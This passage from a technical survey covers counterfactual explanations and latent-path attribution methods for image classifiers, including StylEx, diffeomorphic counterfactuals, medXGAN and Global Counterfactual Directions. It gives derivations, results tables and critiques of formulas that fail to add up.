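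Their method, StylEx, brings the classifier into the GAN's training. It builds on StyleGAN2, an image generator that converts its input into a long list of "style" coordinates before drawing the picture. Earlier work had found that single style coordinates often control a single visible property. StylEx trains an encoder along with the generator, and gives the generator both the code of a photograph and the classifier's output for it. The training loss has four parts:

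Loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls.

The first is the usual adversarial loss and the second is a regularisation term from StyleGAN2. The third compares the photograph with its decoded copy in pixels, LPIPS and latent code. The last, L_cls, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the classifier's outputs for the copy and for the photograph, which measures how much the two probability distributions differ. It therefore penalises reconstruction errors that change the classifier's output, which are the errors that matter most for an explanation.

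StylEx then uses a procedure called AttFind to find single style coordinates that affect the classifier. AttFind shifts each coordinate up and down on a set of images and records the average change in the target class's logit. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase, sets aside the images for which this change alone had a large effect, and repeats on the rest. To explain one image, StylEx can add the most effective remaining change at each step until the classifier's label changes.

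Lang and colleagues measured how often changing at most ten coordinates flipped the label, using 1,000 random images:

| Classifier | GAN trained without the classifier | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

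Training with the classifier made almost no difference for faces, because an ordinary GAN already captures their relevant features. It made a large difference for leaves and retinas, where the signs of disease are small. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates rarely flipped the label, but changing 40 flipped it for 94 percent of images.

People could also recognise the properties. In one test, participants saw animations of one coordinate changing and then had to pick, from two options, the same coordinate on another image. They were right 92 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 65 to 91 percent for coordinates chosen by an earlier method. When asked to describe the top coordinate for the age classifier, every participant used the word "glasses".

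The drawback is that each new classifier needs its own GAN. Lang and colleagues stress that the changes explain the classifier's output and may reflect its biases, so the effect of adding glasses to a face is not evidence of the person's real age.

### What one latent step does to an image

Dombrowski and colleagues kept the decoder separate from the classifier, so one decoder can work with many classifiers. They call their method "diffeomorphic counterfactuals", after diffeomorphisms, which are smooth, invertible maps whose inverses are also smooth. The algorithm is the four-step search without a penalty. The exact version uses a normalizing flow as the decoder, and the approximate version uses an autoencoder or a GAN. Their main contribution is to explain why the search tends to stay near the data manifold.

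By the chain rule, the gradient in latent space is the pixel gradient ∇f multiplied by the transpose of the decoder's Jacobian:

∇_z f(D(z)) = Jᵀ∇f.

One step therefore changes the code by λJᵀ∇f. For a small step, the image changes by J times the change in the code, so

D(z + λJᵀ∇f) ≈ D(z) + λJJᵀ∇f.

A step of the same size in pixel space would have changed the image by λ∇f, so for small steps the two searches differ only by the matrix factor JJᵀ.

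The singular value decomposition of J is UΣVᵀ, where each column uᵢ of U is a direction in pixel space and the singular value σᵢ is the distance the image moves in that direction when the code moves by one unit. Then JJᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ, so a latent step multiplies the part of the gradient along uᵢ by σᵢ², which nearly removes the parts along directions that the decoder hardly produces.

If a decoder for two-pixel images is D(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, 0.01z₂) and the codes follow a standard Gaussian, the images spread out along the first pixel but stay within a few hundredths of zero in the second. The decoder's singular values are 1 and 0.01, so JJᵀ multiplies the two directions by 1 and 0.0001. If training left the classifier very sensitive to the second pixel, the pixel gradient might be (1, 100). A pixel step then moves the image by λ(1, 100), almost straight off the manifold, while a latent step moves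 it by λ(1, 0.01), almost entirely along the manifold. The factor 0.01 enters twice, once in converting the pixel gradient to a latent gradient and once in converting the latent step to a change in the image.

This calculation is for plain gradient ascent, but Dombrowski and colleagues ran their experiments with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each coordinate separately. Adam's first step changes z₁ and z₂ by the same amount, however different their gradients are. In the example, the second direction would then be scaled by 0.01 relative to the first, rather than by 0.0001. The image would still stay close to the manifold, but not as close as with plain gradient ascent.

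The matrix JJᵀ also differs from the projection onto the tangent space from the previous section, which would multiply the two directions by 1 and 0. The projection weights all directions along the manifold equally, whereas JJᵀ weights them by the square of their singular values. If changing the hair has a singular value of 3 and changing the make-up has one of 1, and the classifier is equally sensitive to both, the search changes the hair nine times as fast. Two decoders with the same range can therefore lead to different counterfactuals for the same classifier.

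### The two theorems

The example assumed that the decoder has small singular values across the manifold. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that a well-trained decoder must have them if the data are concentrated tightly enough. They assume that realistic images fill a thin layer S of thickness δ around a surface with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. Let p be the distribution of real images and q the distribution of images that the flow produces from Gaussian codes. By their first theorem, if the KL divergence between p and q is below some ε < 1, the factors by which JJᵀ scales directions across the layer go to zero as δ does.

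The proof begins by showing that most of the flow's images lie in the layer. Since ln(1/a) is never less than 1 − a,

ε > ∫_S p ln(p/q) dx ≥ ∫_S p(1 − q/p) dx = 1 − ∫_S q dx.

A share of more than 1 − ε of the flow's images therefore falls inside S. The Gaussian density of the codes has a maximum, so a latent region with that much probability cannot be arbitrarily thin. As the layer gets thinner, the flow must squeeze a latent region of roughly constant width into it, which requires ever smaller singular values. In the two-pixel example, squeezing a spread of 1 into a spread of 0.01 takes a singular value of 0.01.

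The second theorem covers autoencoders and GANs, which usually have fewer latent coordinates than pixels. These decoders cannot move the image at all in some directions, so JJᵀ is zero there. For the other directions across the layer, the theorem assumes that the decoder's range contains the whole data manifold and extends a little beyond it in those directions. A curve of decoded images that crosses the layer is shorter than δ in pixels, but the matching curve of codes has some length ℓ that does not shrink with δ, because it runs from codes for improbable images through codes for probable ones and out again. Moving one unit along the curve of codes therefore moves the image by at most about δ/ℓ in pixels, and JJᵀ multiplies this direction by at most about (δ/ℓ)².

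Both results describe a limit, while real images have a fixed and unknown spread around any surface. The first theorem's condition also can't be checked directly. Training a flow minimises the KL divergence only up to a constant that depends on the unknown distribution p, so we can't tell from a low training loss how small the divergence is. And because the inequality concerns total probability, we can infer little from it about the Jacobian at a rare image. Finally, nothing in the search pulls the code back if hundreds of small steps carry it into an improbable region.

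Dombrowski and colleagues found the predicted pattern when they computed the eigenvalues of JJᵀ, which are the squared singular values of J, at 100 images from each of their data sets. A few eigenvalues were large and many were small. The directions with large eigenvalues also give an estimate of the tangent space, so a trained flow can be used to estimate it even when the data manifold is unknown.

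### What the decoder has to satisfy

The derivation requires a smooth decoder, since otherwise J does not exist. Isolated kinks do little harm, but if the decoder bends sharply, the approximation above is valid only for tiny steps. A larger step can lead to an unexpected image and even lower the score. Some autoencoders round each code to the nearest entry in a fixed list, so their output jumps from one image to another and there is no continuous path to follow.

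If the decoder's Jacobian has full column rank, every small movement in latent space changes the image to first order. Without it, a gradient search can get stuck where the score could still be raised. For example, the one-pixel decoder D(z) = z³ is smooth, produces every pixel value and never produces the same value from two codes. But its derivative is zero at z = 0, so with the classifier f(x) = x, a search that starts there never moves, although a brighter pixel would raise the score. A latent coordinate that has no effect anywhere is less serious, because its gradient is zero and the search ignores it. However, it makes latent distance less meaningful, since two codes can be far apart and give the same image.

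A decoder's Jacobian can have full column rank everywhere without the decoder being invertible. For example, D(z) = (cos z, sin z) gives the same image at z = 0 and z = 2π. With a less regular decoder, the Jacobian may differ between two codes for the same image and lead to different counterfactuals. GANs also commonly have no code for a given image, so the decoded copy doesn't fully match the original. When Dombrowski and colleagues inverted a GAN trained on CelebA, an arm in one photograph wasn't reproduced properly.

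Finally, the decoder must be able to generate the full range of the data, including every feature the classifier uses. The GAN that produced only healthy retinas fails this condition completely, which is easy to notice because no label ever flips. Partial coverage is harder to detect. If a classifier uses both hair colour and a small mark on the skin, but the decoder can reproduce only the hair colour, the search may still succeed by changing the hair, without revealing that the classifier also uses the mark.

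A normalizing flow made of smooth layers meets all four conditions by construction. But its range is all of pixel space, so only the small singular values keep the search away from unrealistic images. A decoder's range can also contain adversarial examples. A later section discusses these, along with searches that use a curved notion of distance.

### Tests of diffeomorphic counterfactuals

The clearest test used artificial data whose manifold is known exactly. Dombrowski and colleagues took points on a helix of radius 1 in three-dimensional space, trained a flow on them, and trained a classifier to separate the upper half from the lower. They then ran 1,000 successful searches in the original space and 1,000 in latent space. The median distance from the end point to the helix was 2.34 for the original-space searches and 0.01 for the latent-space searches.

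The image experiments used four data sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CelebA (faces), CheXpert (chest X-rays) and Mall (frames from a camera in a shopping mall). The searches turned fours into nines, made faces blond, and turned healthy X-rays into ones that the classifier labelled as showing an enlarged heart. For the mall pictures, a network estimated the number of pedestrians, and the search raised or lowered that estimate. The latent search reached 99 percent confidence for 498 of 500 digits, 496 of 500 faces and 990 of 1,000 X-rays.

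The changes were mostly as expected. The gap at the top of a four closed into the loop of a nine, while the stroke width and slant stayed the same. The faces changed mainly around the hair. In the X-rays, the central region became brighter, which made the heart look larger.

The table shows the average distance between each altered image and its original. The adversarial examples come from a search in pixel space.

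| Data set | Pixel distance: adversarial example | Pixel distance: counterfactual | Latent distance: adversarial example | Latent distance: counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.54 | 4.82 | 41.86 | 35.26 |
| CelebA | 2.84 | 19.10 | 473.72 | 138.35 |
| CheXpert | 1.59 | 13.69 | 355.50 | 64.90 |
| Mall, more people | 1.33 | 15.90 | 142.50 | 116.85 |
| Mall, fewer people | 1.34 | 10.98 | 160.53 | 78.56 |

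The adversarial examples were always closer in pixels and farther in latent space than the counterfactuals. This fits the theory, because a small movement across the manifold requires a large change in the code. In the two-pixel example, changing the second pixel by 0.01 means changing z₂ by 1. However, the comparison favours the counterfactuals, because they were found by searching the same latent space in which the distances were measured. The result for digits is also weak. On average, a counterfactual was 35.26 from its own original in latent space and 39.91 from all the fours in the comparison, so it was hardly closer to its original than to the fours.

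Dombrowski and colleagues also ran a more independent test, checking whether a different classifier would agree with the new label. They trained support vector machines, a simple type of classifier, which reached accuracies of 92 percent on MNIST, 85 percent on CelebA and 70 percent on CheXpert. On all three datasets, the support vector machines gave the target label to the counterfactuals significantly more often than to the adversarial examples. Results were similar with a second pedestrian-counting network. The adversarial examples had made the first network detect people in empty places and miss plainly visible people, but they did not fool the second.

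Such agreement is evidence that the changes are meaningful, but it does not measure how well they explain the original classifier. If that classifier relied on an unusual cue, a faithful counterfactual would alter the cue, but a second classifier's prediction might not change. The classifier for X-rays is also a rather unreliable check because its accuracy is only 70 percent.

The researchers then found the ten test images closest to each altered image in pixel distance. Counterfactuals had more neighbours from the target class than adversarial examples did. But this test is hard for an adversarial example to pass. On CelebA, it is only 2.84 from the original, while different faces are around 40 apart on average, so it will usually keep the original's neighbours.

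Another measure, IM1, divides the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained only on the target class by that of an autoencoder trained only on the original class. A low value means the image looks more like the target class. On MNIST the average was 2.25 for the originals, 1.60 for the adversarial examples and 1.06 for the counterfactuals. On CelebA the values were 1.16, 1.14 and 0.81. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have criticised IM1. They did not use FID because it would mostly have measured the quality of the decoder.

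The results for the approximate version are mainly examples. A variational autoencoder gave slightly blurry digits, while a GAN gave sharper ones with stray pixels. On CelebA, the GAN's counterfactuals often changed the background as well as the hair, which the researchers attribute to imperfect inversion and the quality of the GAN. With a pretrained StyleGAN, the method worked on portraits of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which it shrank to 64 by 64 before passing them to the classifier. Working at this resolution is the approximate version's main advantage over flows, but the evidence that it stays on the manifold is weaker because the measurements above come from flows.

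### Counterfactual Attacks and scores for labelled attributes

Goldwasser and Hooker use almost the same search in their 2025 method, Counterfactual Attacks. In 2022, Dombrowski and colleagues had already published a counterfactual method based on repeated gradient ascent steps, although Goldwasser and Hooker describe theirs as the first. They add a way to describe the result in words and argue for using existing generators without modification.

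On MNIST, with a small variational autoencoder as the decoder, the intermediate images help explain a classifier's mistakes. In one example, the classifier labeled a 6 as a 0. Along the path to the correct label, the stroke at the top left grew longer and the probability of "6" rose with each step, which suggests that the original stroke was too short.

For faces they used StyleGAN3, a later version of StyleGAN. They left its design and training procedure unchanged, but had to adapt a pretrained model to CelebA, which took three days on four graphics cards. They explained classifiers for smiling, youth, attractiveness and gender, with accuracies from 80 to 91 percent. The search stopped at a probability of 0.75, or at 0.25 if the original prediction was positive. These thresholds are much less extreme than 99 percent, so they should leave more of the original face intact.

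CelebA labels each photograph with attributes such as "wearing lipstick" or "arched eyebrows". For each attribute a, Goldwasser and Hooker train a model gₐ to predict the label, and define the attribute's score as

φₐ = (gₐ(x*) − gₐ(x)) / (range of possible values).

The range is 1 for a yes-or-no attribute, so a score of −0.6 for lipstick means the predicted probability of lipstick fell by 0.6 from the original to the counterfactual.

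Each attribute has a logistic regression fitted to the latent codes of 10,000 photographs, which avoids training a neural network for every attribute. Each regression has a weight vector wₐ, and the log-odds of the attribute change by wₐ · (z* − z₀) during the search. The score depends on both how far the code has moved in the attribute's direction and where it started. A rise of 2 in the log-odds takes a probability from 0.50 to 0.88, for a score of 0.38. If the probability was already 0.98, the same rise gives a score below 0.02.

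Averaging the scores over many images summarizes the classifier's behavior, provided the sign is reversed when the search lowered the prediction. Across 100 counterfactuals, the classifiers associated youth, attractiveness and femininity with make-up, lipstick and arched eyebrows. Averaging is quicker than inspecting each pair of faces and can reveal patterns that are hard to see in a single image.

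The scores are limited by the quality of the decoder and the labels. StyleGAN3 reproduced some photographs poorly, changing the profile, eyes or hair. In one counterfactual for the gender classifier, the hair became visibly shorter, but no score showed it because CelebA has no label for hair length. Goldwasser and Hooker did not compare their method with a wide range of others because they aimed for ease of use rather than the best images.

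Another problem is that the scores describe what changed in the image but don't divide the classifier's response among those changes. The formula for φₐ does not contain f, so the classifier affects the scores only through its role in the search. If the decoder tends to add make-up whenever it adds lipstick, both attributes can score highly even when the classifier responds only to lipstick. The scores also need not add up to the change in f.

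## Adding up gradients along a decoded latent line (from 2020)

Path attribution divides the classifier's response among the changes in an image, which the attribute scores of Goldwasser and Hooker do not, but it needs a path between the image and its counterfactual. The simplest way to get a realistic path is to draw a straight line between the latent codes of the two images and decode the points along it.

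### From a latent line to pixel scores

Let z′ be the code of the baseline and z the code of the image x. The line between them is z(t) = z′ + t(z − z′), and decoding it gives the path of images γ(t) = D(z(t)). The code moves in a straight line at constant speed, but the image usually follows a curve at varying speed because the decoder is nonlinear.

For example, a decoder with a single latent coordinate, the angle θ, could produce two-pixel images D(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ), which all lie on a circle of radius 1. The decoder turns the latent line from θ = 0° to θ = 90° into a quarter of that circle, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), with its midpoint at about (0.71, 0.71). The straight line through pixel space between the same two images has its midpoint at (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the circle, so the decoder cannot produce it.

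The general attribution formula needs the speed of each pixel, which the chain rule supplies:

dγᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ(z(t)) · (zⱼ − z′ⱼ),

where Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of pixel i with respect to latent coordinate j. Pixel i therefore receives

Aᵢ = Σⱼ (zⱼ − z′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(D(z(t))) · Jᵢⱼ(z(t)) dt.

Each term in this sum belongs to one pixel and one latent coordinate. Adding the terms over all coordinates gives a pixel's score. Adding them over all pixels gives a coordinate's score, which is what ordinary IG would return for the combined function f(D(z)). Both sets of scores add up to f(D(z)) − f(D(z′)).

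In practice there is no need to compute the Jacobian. One can decode a series of codes along the line, compute the classifier's gradient g at each decoded image, and use the difference between neighbouring images as the pixel change:

Aᵢ ≈ Σₖ ½(gᵢ(k) + gᵢ(k+1)) · (γᵢ(k+1) − γᵢ(k)).

The decoder only has to run forwards, so the extra cost compared with IG is one decoding for each point on the path.

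### Enhanced Integrated Gradients

The first use of this idea was in genetics. Before a cell makes a protein, it copies the gene into RNA and cuts pieces out of the copy. The pieces that can remain are called exons, and different tissues may keep or skip the same exon. In *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020) wanted to explain a network that predicts how often a mouse tissue keeps the middle of three exons. The network's input is a list of 1,357 features of the exons and the RNA around them.

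IG suited this task badly. An all-zero baseline makes no biological sense, since an exon cannot have length zero, and points on a straight line may look unlike any real exon. Jha and colleagues therefore trained an autoencoder on the features and built a path in three parts:

1. a short straight line from the baseline x′ to its decoded copy D(E(x′));
2. the decoded latent line from D(E(x′)) to D(E(x));
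3. a short straight line from D(E(x)) to the input x.

The two links account for the reconstruction error by connecting the path to the true endpoints, so the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). The attributions along the last link add up to f(x) − f(D(E(x))), so listing them separately would show how much of the score the decoder failed to reproduce. However, the links are straight lines through the input space, so they can leave the manifold.

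Jha and colleagues also used completeness to check numerical accuracy, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. They repeated the calculation with half the step size and settled on 250 points per path.

They also built paths without a decoder, by linking each training example to its nearest neighbours and taking the shortest route through the resulting network. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) also builds its paths from observed samples, on the grounds that the quality of a generative model limits any explanation that relies on it.

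To compare the methods, Jha and colleagues grouped the features into 781 sets of closely related ones and counted the sets whose attributions were significantly larger for exons regulated in the brain than for a random selection. With the all-zero baseline, IG's straight line gave none, the decoded latent line gave 85, and the neighbour path in the original space gave 488. With a baseline representing an average exon, which was the decoder's output for the zero code, the straight line gave 73 sets and the other paths gave between 354 and 534. With typical exons that every tissue keeps as baselines, all the paths gave similar numbers, and the straight line gave the most, at 621.

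So the path made a large difference when the baseline was poor but little when it was good. Jha and colleagues point out that more findings are not necessarily better, because nobody knows the full set of relevant features. But a second test gave similar results. With the typical exons as baseline, both the straight line and the decoded line ranked known regulatory features higher than Deep SHAP, a competing attribution method, did. A later study, *Identifying common transcriptome signatures of cancer by interpreting deep learning models* (2022), took its baseline from the latent space but returned to a straight path through the original features.

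The method also suggested that a protein called A1CF regulates splicing in the liver, and data from mice without the A1CF gene supported this. Jha and colleagues ran all four of their paths with two baselines for this analysis, so the finding is evidence for the approach as a whole more than for the latent line.

On handwritten digits, they explained what distinguishes 300 fives from a typical three. Scores computed along the decoded line were positive for the stroke at the top left, which a five has and a three lacks. They then trained new networks to tell fives from each of the other digits using only the significant pixels, which made up 8 to 20 percent of the image. These networks lost at most 1.44 percentage points of accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information.

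Wherever Jha and colleagues used a latent path, the network they explained took the encoder's code as its input, so f(x) = h(E(x)) for some smaller network h. This limits what the experiments show about image classifiers in general. A change to the pixels that leaves the code unchanged also leaves f(x) unchanged. An ordinary classifier does not take its input from the encoder, so it can be very sensitive to changes that the autoencoder would discard.

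### Explaining a classifier's uncertainty

Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, asked which pixels make a classifier unsure. In one photograph from a set of cats and dogs, for instance, plain IG blamed a leash and a human hand. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

H(x) = −Σ_c f_c(x) · log f_c(x),

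where f_c is the probability of class c. The entropy is zero when the classifier is certain and highest when it gives all classes the same probability.

Their baseline is a realistic image similar to x that the classifier places in the same class with near certainty. For an ambiguous five, this would be a clear five. They find it by searching the latent space of a VAE for the code that minimises

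d(D(z), x) + (1/2m) · Σⱼ zⱼ²,

subject to the classifier being almost certain. Here d is a distance between images and m is the number of latent coordinates. The second term favours codes that are probable under the VAE. A second search without the condition finds the best code for x itself, which reduces the reconstruction error compared with using the encoder's output directly.

The path is the decoded line between these two codes, followed by a short straight link to x. Perez and colleagues use the chain-rule formula above with H in place of f. Because the baseline's entropy is close to zero, the attributions account for nearly all of H(x), so the formula passes the completeness check. They report no significant difference in entropy between images and their decoded copies.

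They also ran IG from the same counterfactual baseline, so their experiments separate the effect of the path from that of the baseline better than those of Jha and colleagues. The table shows how well each method ranked the pixels. The test starts from a blurred image, restores pixels starting with those that reduce the entropy most, and measures the area above the entropy curve, so higher scores are better. The last three columns show results for classifiers of face attributes in CelebA.

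| Method | Digits | Clothing | Smile | Arched eyebrows | Bags under eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, plain baseline | 0.998 | 0.759 | 0.354 | 0.155 | 0.143 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.999 | 0.901 | 0.584 | 0.422 | 0.361 |
| IG, counterfactual baseline | 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.600 | 0.396 | 0.325 |
| Decoded line, counterfactual baseline | 0.999 | 0.920 | 0.737 | 0.429 | 0.433 |

The last two rows differ only in the path. The decoded line did clearly better for smiles and bags under the eyes, and slightly better for eyebrows and clothing. In a second test, which blurs the most confusing pixels and records how far the entropy falls, the straight path did slightly better on digits and clothing, but the decoded line still did better on faces. Perez and colleagues suggest that a simple grey image and its counterfactual are so similar that a straight line between them stays realistic.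 Two faces differ more, so blending them produces less realistic images.

They also report that the results hardly changed once the VAE had enough latent coordinates, and that fairly inaccurate reconstructions still gave good scores. However, heavy blur produces unrealistic test images and lowered the scores of every method. Unlike the usual counterfactual, the baseline has the same label as x, so we can't assume that the improvement carries over to explanations of a class score.

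### medXGAN and the split latent code

*medXGAN* (Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues, 2022) provides a healthy version of a medical scan without the search this usually takes. It trains a GAN whose latent code has two parts, z₁ for anatomy and z₂ for signs of disease. During training, the generator G receives a z₂ of zero for a healthy scan and a z₂ drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution for a diseased one, because the same anatomy can show a disease in many ways.

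Training uses the classifier but does not change it. The loss includes the term −log p(y | G(z₁, z₂)), where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the intended label y. This term encourages z₂ to control whatever features the classifier uses to predict disease.

To explain a real scan, Dravid and colleagues search for the z₁ and z₂ that reproduce both its pixels and the classifier's output. They then set z₂ to zero to get the baseline, an image of the same anatomy without the disease, which they call the "negative realization". The path is G(z₁, αz₂), with α rising from 0 to 1, so the anatomy stays fixed while the disease gradually appears.

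The method uses a continuous code because an ordinary on-off label can leave healthy and diseased images on separate surfaces, with nothing realistic between them. In the published examples, the classifier's output rose steadily along the path. But training almost never uses the codes in between. For brain scans, z₂ has 100 coordinates. Healthy scans have a z₂ of zero, while a random Gaussian vector of that size nearly always has a length close to 10. A code halfway along the path has a length of about 5, which is very unlikely in a random draw. The images in the middle of the path are therefore realistic only if the generator happens to interpolate well.

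#### What the 99.2 percent means

Dravid and colleagues tested whether the generator had captured what the classifier responds to. They generated 1,000 anatomies, each with one healthy and three diseased versions, and gave all 4,000 images to the classifier. For brain tumours, the classifier returned the intended label for 99.2 percent of the generated images but was right on only 85.2 percent of real scans. For COVID-19 in chest X-rays, the figures were 93.7 percent and 75.0 percent.

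A classifier can score higher on generated scans than on real ones because each generated scan is scored against the label given to the generator, and training rewarded the generator for images on which the classifier agreed with that label. The higher score doesn't mean that the classifier has become better at finding tumours. It shows that the generator has learned to produce what the classifier labels as a tumour, which is useful for explaining that classifier. It also suggests that the generated scans are clearer cases than real ones and include few of the ambiguous scans on which the classifier makes mistakes. The classifier's errors, which are often what most needs explaining, may therefore be poorly represented.

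Part of the difference for brain scans may come from the cut-off between "tumour" and "no tumour". The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on a cut-off, was 0.995 for generated scans and 0.975 for real ones. The difference in area was much larger for chest X-rays, at 0.980 for generated images and 0.763 for real ones.

#### Localization results

Dravid and colleagues call their attribution method Latent Integrated Gradients. On brain scans, its maps looked cleaner than those from IG with a black baseline and gave non-zero scores to about a fifth as many pixels (a ratio of 0.21). The comparison did not use tumour outlines drawn by experts, so it does not show whether the maps marked the right places. It also changed both the baseline and the path. Much of the reduction probably comes from the baseline, because a pixel that is the same in the healthy and diseased versions scores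 zero, whereas almost every pixel of the brain differs from a black baseline.

Another test highlighted pixels using the difference between the two generated images, without gradients. Replacing those pixels with the image's average brightness lowered the classifier's disease probability by 0.97 on average for brain scans. The drop was 0.89 with Grad-CAM, a common method that produces coarse heat maps from a network's last convolutional layer. These results support the counterfactuals but do not test the path.

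The generator reproduced some scans badly, such as heavily zoomed-in ones. Latent Integrated Gradients always explains the decoded copy, because its path never continues to the real scan. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, provide some evidence of how this harms the explanations. They compared a VAE-based version of the method with their own, which runs IG from a decoded healthy counterfactual to the real image. Their version of Latent Integrated Gradients blends the two decoded images in pixel space, so the comparison doesn't test curved paths. But it differs from their own method only in ending at the decoded copy, so the comparison shows the effect of leaving out the real image.

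On brain scans, 84 percent of the attribution fell outside the annotated disease region with the copy, compared with 61 percent with the real image. The shares were 96 and 88 percent on chest X-rays, and 80 and 72 percent on pressure recordings from the oesophagus. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that a better generative model could improve the results for the copy.

#### A formula that does not add up

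Dravid and colleagues write the score of pixel i as its total change multiplied by its average gradient:

Lᵢ = (γᵢ(1) − γᵢ(0)) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) dt.

This is the IG formula with decoded images in place of blended ones. The formula moves each pixel's rate of change outside the integral, which is correct for IG but not for a curved path, where that rate varies.

A single pixel is enough to show the problem. Let the score be f(x) = x² and let the decoder brighten the pixel as γ(t) = t². The score rises from 0 to 1. The gradient along the path is 2t², with an average of 2/3, so the formula gives 2/3 instead of 1. The missing third arises because the pixel changes fastest towards the end, when the gradient is also largest. In general,

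Aᵢ − Lᵢ = the covariance over t of pixel i's gradient and its speed.

The formula is therefore exact if a pixel's speed or its gradient is constant, and it can err in either direction otherwise. A pixel that brightens and then returns to its original value always gets an attribution of zero, even if the classifier's score was much more sensitive to it on the way up than on the way down. Unlike a true path integral, the result also depends on how quickly the path passes through each part of the latent line. The remedy is to multiply each gradient by the pixel's change at that step before summing, as in the sum at the start of this section's derivation.

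### Global Counterfactual Directions

All these methods need the classifier's gradient, which is unavailable when one can only send the classifier images and receive scores. Sobieski and Biecek developed a method for this "black-box" case in *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024). Their decoder is a diffusion autoencoder, a diffusion model that represents an image with a short code and a noise image. The code, typically 512 numbers, describes the content, and the noise image holds small details such as single strands of hair. Their method keeps the noise image fixed and changes only the code.

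The method starts with one source image, decodes thousands of small random variations of its latent code, and records two numbers for each: the classifier's score and the perceptual distance (LPIPS) from the source. It then trains a small network to predict both numbers from the code. This network approximates the classifier, and its gradient, which is easy to compute, gives a direction in latent space that should change the score without changing the image much. To explain another image, the method moves that image's code along the same direction and chooses the best of 128 step sizes.

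A latent direction found from one image flipped the classifier's label for most other images. The success rate was 96.0 to 97.5 percent on CelebA faces, for classifiers of age and smiling. On chest X-rays, it ranged from 74.7 percent for lung lesions to 91.4 percent for lung opacity. The choice of source image had little effect on the success rate, but directions from different sources changed the faces in different ways.

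Since each image moves along a straight latent line, the intermediate images form a decoded path, and Sobieski and Biecek use it for attribution. They replace the gradient with a ratio of differences. If Δf(k) is the change in score at step k of the path and Δᵢ(k) is the change in pixel i, their formula is

Bᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/(m − 1) · Σₖ Δf(k)/Δᵢ(k),

where m is the number of images and steps with no change in the pixel count as zero.

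This formula is not complete either, and the problem is more serious than in Latent Integrated Gradients. A partial derivative measures the effect of changing one pixel while the others stay the same. Here all the pixels change together, but the ratio for each pixel uses the whole change in score. If a pixel changes in equal steps, Δᵢ(k) equals (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/(m − 1), the two cancel, and the pixel receives the full difference in score. With 1,000 such pixels, the attributions add up to 1,000 times the correct total, and pixels that the classifier ignores get as much credit as those it uses.

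This also explains why they got a meaningless map when they applied the formula to the straight line from a black image. They concluded from that map that IG is hard to convert into a black-box method. On that line, every pixel changes in equal steps, so the formula gives the same score to every pixel that isn't black.

On a decoded path the steps are unequal, so the map shows some structure, but it can be misleading. Suppose the path has two steps and the classifier's score rises from 0 to 1 in the first. Pixel A goes from 0 to 0.9 to 1 and causes the whole rise, while pixel B goes from 0 to 0.1 to 1 and has no effect. The formula gives A an attribution of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and B an attribution of 0.5/0.1 = 5. B's is larger because its value changed less during the step in which the score rose.

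In an example for smiling, Sobieski and Biecek's map emphasised the teeth and the tip of the nose and gave almost no credit to a hair clip that had also changed. In their quantitative tests, the maps were more concise than the plain difference between image and counterfactual on every data set. Conciseness does not show that the maps credit the right pixels, and the formula gives no reason to expect that they do. The counterfactuals do not depend on the formula.

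### Why a realistic path can still give noisy scores

Even with a correct formula, a realistic path is not enough to prevent noisy scores. The earlier example of two classifiers that agree whenever two pixels are equal showed this for a flat manifold, where the straight line is itself on the manifold. On the circle, the straight line and the on-manifold path differ, so their scores can be compared. As an illustration, let x and y be the two pixel values and let the classifier's score be

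f(x, y) = y + c · x(1 − x² − y²).

The bracket is zero everywhere on the circle, so f equals y for every realistic image, whatever the value of c. Off the circle, c strongly affects f. The score rises from 0 to 1 between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

On the circle, the gradient is (−2cx², 1 − 2cxy). Moving along the arc, x changes at the rate −sin θ and y at the rate cos θ, so the attributions are

Aₓ = ∫ 2c · cos²θ · sin θ dθ = 2c/3,

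A_y = ∫ (1 − 2c · cos θ · sin θ) · cos θ dθ = 1 − 2c/3,

with θ running from 0 to π/2. The table compares this with other ways of calculating the scores. "Tangent gradient" means that the gradient is projected onto the direction of the circle before the multiplication.

| Path and formula | Score of x | Score of y | Sum | Scores for c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, IG | c/3 | 1 − c/3 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
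| Arc, chain-rule formula | 2c/3 | 1 − 2c/3 | 1 | 2 and −1 |
| Arc, change times average gradient | c | 1 − 2c/π | 1 + 0.36c | 3 and −0.91 |
| Arc, tangent gradient | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.33 and 0.67 |

The arc stays on the manifold, but the attributions along it depend on c twice as strongly as those along the straight line. Like the noise in IG, the off-manifold part of the gradient cancels when the attributions are summed and distorts only the individual scores, so a completeness check cannot detect it. Choosing a different on-manifold path does not reliably remove the distortion. In a real image, the same effect can spread over thousands of pixels.

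Suppose the data lie on a surface of d dimensions in a space of D pixels. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that for any classifier and any target heat map, there is a second classifier that gives exactly the same scores on the data but whose gradient closely matches the target. If the gradient and the target are both scaled so that their entries lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error between them is at most d/D. For a surface of 10 dimensions in a space of 1,024 pixels, this bound is about 0.01.

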